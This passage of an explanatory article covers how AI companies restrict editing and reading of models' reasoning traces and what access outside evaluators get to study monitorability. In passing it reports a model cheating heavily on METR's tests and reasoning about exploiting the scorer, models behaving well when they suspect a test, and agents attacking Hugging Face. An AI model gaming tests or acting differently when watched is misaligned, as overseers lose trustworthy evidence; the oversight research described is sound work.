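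AISI's 40-minute estimate for GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning gives a rough idea of how difficult the tasks would have to be. 凤凰网 points out that the figure is an estimate of the problems' difficulty, so it isn't a sharp limit on what the model can do. But most two-turn tasks that a researcher would naturally write, including the one about televisions, are far easier, so a null result on them would be almost uninformative for this model.

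Harder tasks would help for now, but probably not indefinitely. OpenAI found that some architecture changes, as well as better base models, improve a model's ability to reason without writing. It expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's estimate, found that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the team had anticipated. Tasks that are hard enough for one model may therefore be too easy for its successor. If the effect of deletion shrinks from 8 points to 1 between two versions, the newer model may rely less on its earlier reasoning in general, or it may find these 200 tasks easy enough to redo without writing.

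## Why companies block edits, and who gets deeper access

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could run these tests on their own closed models, because they hold the parameters and can read and rewrite a trace as anyone can with an open-weight model. They could also let other people do this, but how much they could safely allow depends on what the restrictions are for.

### The reasons companies give

Anthropic blocks edits mainly to prevent distillation. It says that distillers are especially interested in its models' thinking and often work through thousands of fake accounts. A distilled model can gain some of Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic says the prefix check is meant to stop people from exposing Claude's hidden reasoning by changing earlier turns of a conversation. It enforced the check on new accounts first because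 distillation-related abuse is most concentrated there. For the same purpose, it restricts the transfer of reasoning to less capable Claude models, which have weaker safeguards.

OpenAI also presents most of its rules for removing reasoning items as protection against distillation. Its *Security* news page lists a post from 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. It also openly gave competitive reasons for hiding o1's traces. The restriction serves both safety and business interests, so it's hard to tell how much each contributes. Google doesn't seem to have published its reasons for encrypting Gemini's thoughts.

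Anthropic's other stated reason is privacy. A trace can contain private information that people inspecting the transcript can't see, because the trace is encrypted. Some models tie each thinking block to the account that produced it, so a stranger who gets the transcript can't use the reasoning inside. This also makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

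A third possible reason, and a sensible one, is that users could steer a model by planting false thoughts. None of the three companies seems to have said this publicly. ThinkPilot made an open-weight model much less harmful by choosing the first lines of its trace, and other opening lines could presumably make it more harmful.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Anthropic had a concern of this kind. It was already signing Claude's thinking in February 2025, when users could read nearly all of it, so the signature was there to prevent edits, not reading. Ending support for prefills would serve the same purpose. But all three companies still let developers make up entire assistant turns, which can also mislead a model, so they evidently tolerate some steering.

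### Which reasons leave room for researchers

The table matches each restriction with the reason a company has given for it.

| Restriction | Stated reason | Would the reason allow exceptions for approved researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the trace | Distillation; for o1, also competition and user experience | Yes, if they agree not to share it or train on it |
| Rejecting a trace that the user wrote or altered | None found | Yes, if the likely reason is steering and the tests are isolated |
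| Checking the text before a trace | Distillation | Yes, under the same agreement |
| Tying a trace to one account | Privacy and distillation | Yes, for test conversations with no personal data |
| Keeping a trace from less capable models | Distillation | Yes, under the same agreement |

Distillation is a good reason to hide traces, but a weaker reason to reject traces that users write themselves, because those contain none of the model's own reasoning. Some edits also don't require researchers to read the trace. A company could replace a whole trace with dots for a researcher, have the model answer, and return only the answer. The researcher would learn how much the model needed its trace. No company appears to offer this.

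Anthropic acknowledges legitimate reasons to edit earlier messages and offers developers other ways to do some of the same things. They can add or remove tools partway through a conversation, drop the affected reasoning, or have the API summarise old turns. None of these lets a researcher keep a reasoning trace while changing the question that led to it. Anthropic's explanation of the check doesn't include an exemption for research, but the company does exempt older accounts on four models, so it can apply the check selectively.

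A researcher granted an exception could leak a trace or have one stolen, but companies already take that risk when they let evaluators read raw traces.

### What outside researchers lose

The restrictions make it hard to track how models change from one generation to the next. Wang and colleagues could prefill a reply for Claude Opus 4.5, but nobody can repeat that test on Opus 4.6 or later models. Researchers with older accounts could put Fable 5.1's reasoning after an altered question, but they couldn't do the same with Fable 5.2, released ten weeks later. A safety researcher who wants to know whether models are relying less on their written reasoning needs to run the same test on several generations, but may be able to run it on only one.

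Even OpenAI has had to work around limited access to other companies' reasoning traces. In a December 2025 study of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, OpenAI compared its own models with outside models that give access to their full traces. The only Claude model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then ten months old and had several successors. The other two outside models, DeepSeek R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2 Thinking, were open-weight.

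Other people's results are also hard to check, because laboratories can't continue from the reasoning in each other's Fable 5.2 transcripts or repeat Chua and Evans's test on the raw thoughts of later Gemini models.

OpenAI released most of the datasets from its tests of whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour by reading traces (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). It also released code for calculating the score and a new way to filter out cases where random variation swamps the effect of an intervention. Outsiders can run these tests on open-weight models, but for a closed model they would have to use summaries of its reasoning, which could change the score.

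So only developers can run the most direct tests on their newest models. None of them seems to have published figures from editing or prefilling the reasoning of a current closed model. Lanham and colleagues did their experiments at Anthropic, but that was in 2023.

In its monitoring study, OpenAI found that longer reasoning makes misbehaviour easier to detect, and that a monitor does far worse when it has only a model's actions and final outputs. This is a good reason to read traces, but it doesn't show that a model's behaviour depends on them.

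The companies don't appear to have responded directly to these drawbacks. Anthropic comes closest in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), where it says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It has chosen instead to give a few outside organisations deep access and have them publish their evidence and conclusions. This could tell the public more about the models' risks, but it doesn't let other researchers repeat the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, who said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

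### Raw traces under a confidentiality agreement

OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

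In June, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol through the API, again with raw traces. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person would take to do a task that the model has an even chance of completing. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
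| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures reliable. It also observed the model reasoning about its test environment. If a trace contained a plan to exploit the scoring program, researchers with write access could delete the plan, let the model continue many times and see whether it cheated less. METR doesn't mention having permission to do this.

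The agreement also gave OpenAI considerable control over publication. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. It therefore advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

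### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". This goes well beyond the access an ordinary API customer gets. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

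Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Сизов doesn't mention raw traces or permission to edit them. METR can probably read the traces, since it could in the pilot earlier in the year and now has broader access. If Anthropic's risk teams have tools for editing traces, METR may have them too, but no public statement seems to confirm this.

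However, readers may not see much of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers, which is similar to its argument about distillation.

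For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This right is broader than the categories in the October announcement, so the assessment may have had separate terms. If the broader terms applied to an experiment on Claude's traces, Anthropic could let METR publish how often an edit changed the answer but redact the edited sentence.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

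OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings.

Apollo Research had argued for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators often received only a model's final version, shortly before its release. Apollo says tests at that stage couldn't have caught problems like the one behind the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

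Transluce has published the clearest terms for access to raw reasoning traces. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff may review the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and can use some of their own tools and tests. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access, and it can't publish results about internal-only models.

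Published descriptions of the other three assessors' access are less specific. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's account of what they receive. The table lists each assessor's likely access, with METR's work at Anthropic for comparison.

| Assessor | Subject | Raw traces | Editing traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Yes | Not mentioned |
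| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Probably | Not mentioned |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Probably | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Probably | Not mentioned |

Apollo Research and METR will probably see raw reasoning, judging by the work they will do. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. One question the team will study is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, which would be very hard to answer from summaries. METR will receive records of training and test runs, which normally include what the model wrote.

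Some of these assessors might be able to edit traces, although nobody has announced it. OpenAI says METR can generate text with saved versions of a model and design its own experiments to draw out misbehaviour. Apollo will get the tools and computing power for independent testing. If OpenAI's internal software lets them start the model from any text, they could insert a sentence into a trace and let the model continue, but they could only read traces if the software works like the public API.

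Apollo would have a use for such edits. It has worked with OpenAI on how models behave when they know they are being tested or overseen. Suppose a model writes "this is probably a test" and then behaves well. Researchers could remove that sentence, along with any similar ones the model writes afterwards, and see whether it still behaves well. This would help show whether good behaviour in tests reliably predicts behaviour elsewhere.

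Critics say the programme falls short of what OpenAI promised. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none can see the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

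OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The assessors' reports may show whether that access includes editing traces. Transluce can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions, and how those decisions affected its conclusions, so if OpenAI refuses a request to edit a trace, that should become public.
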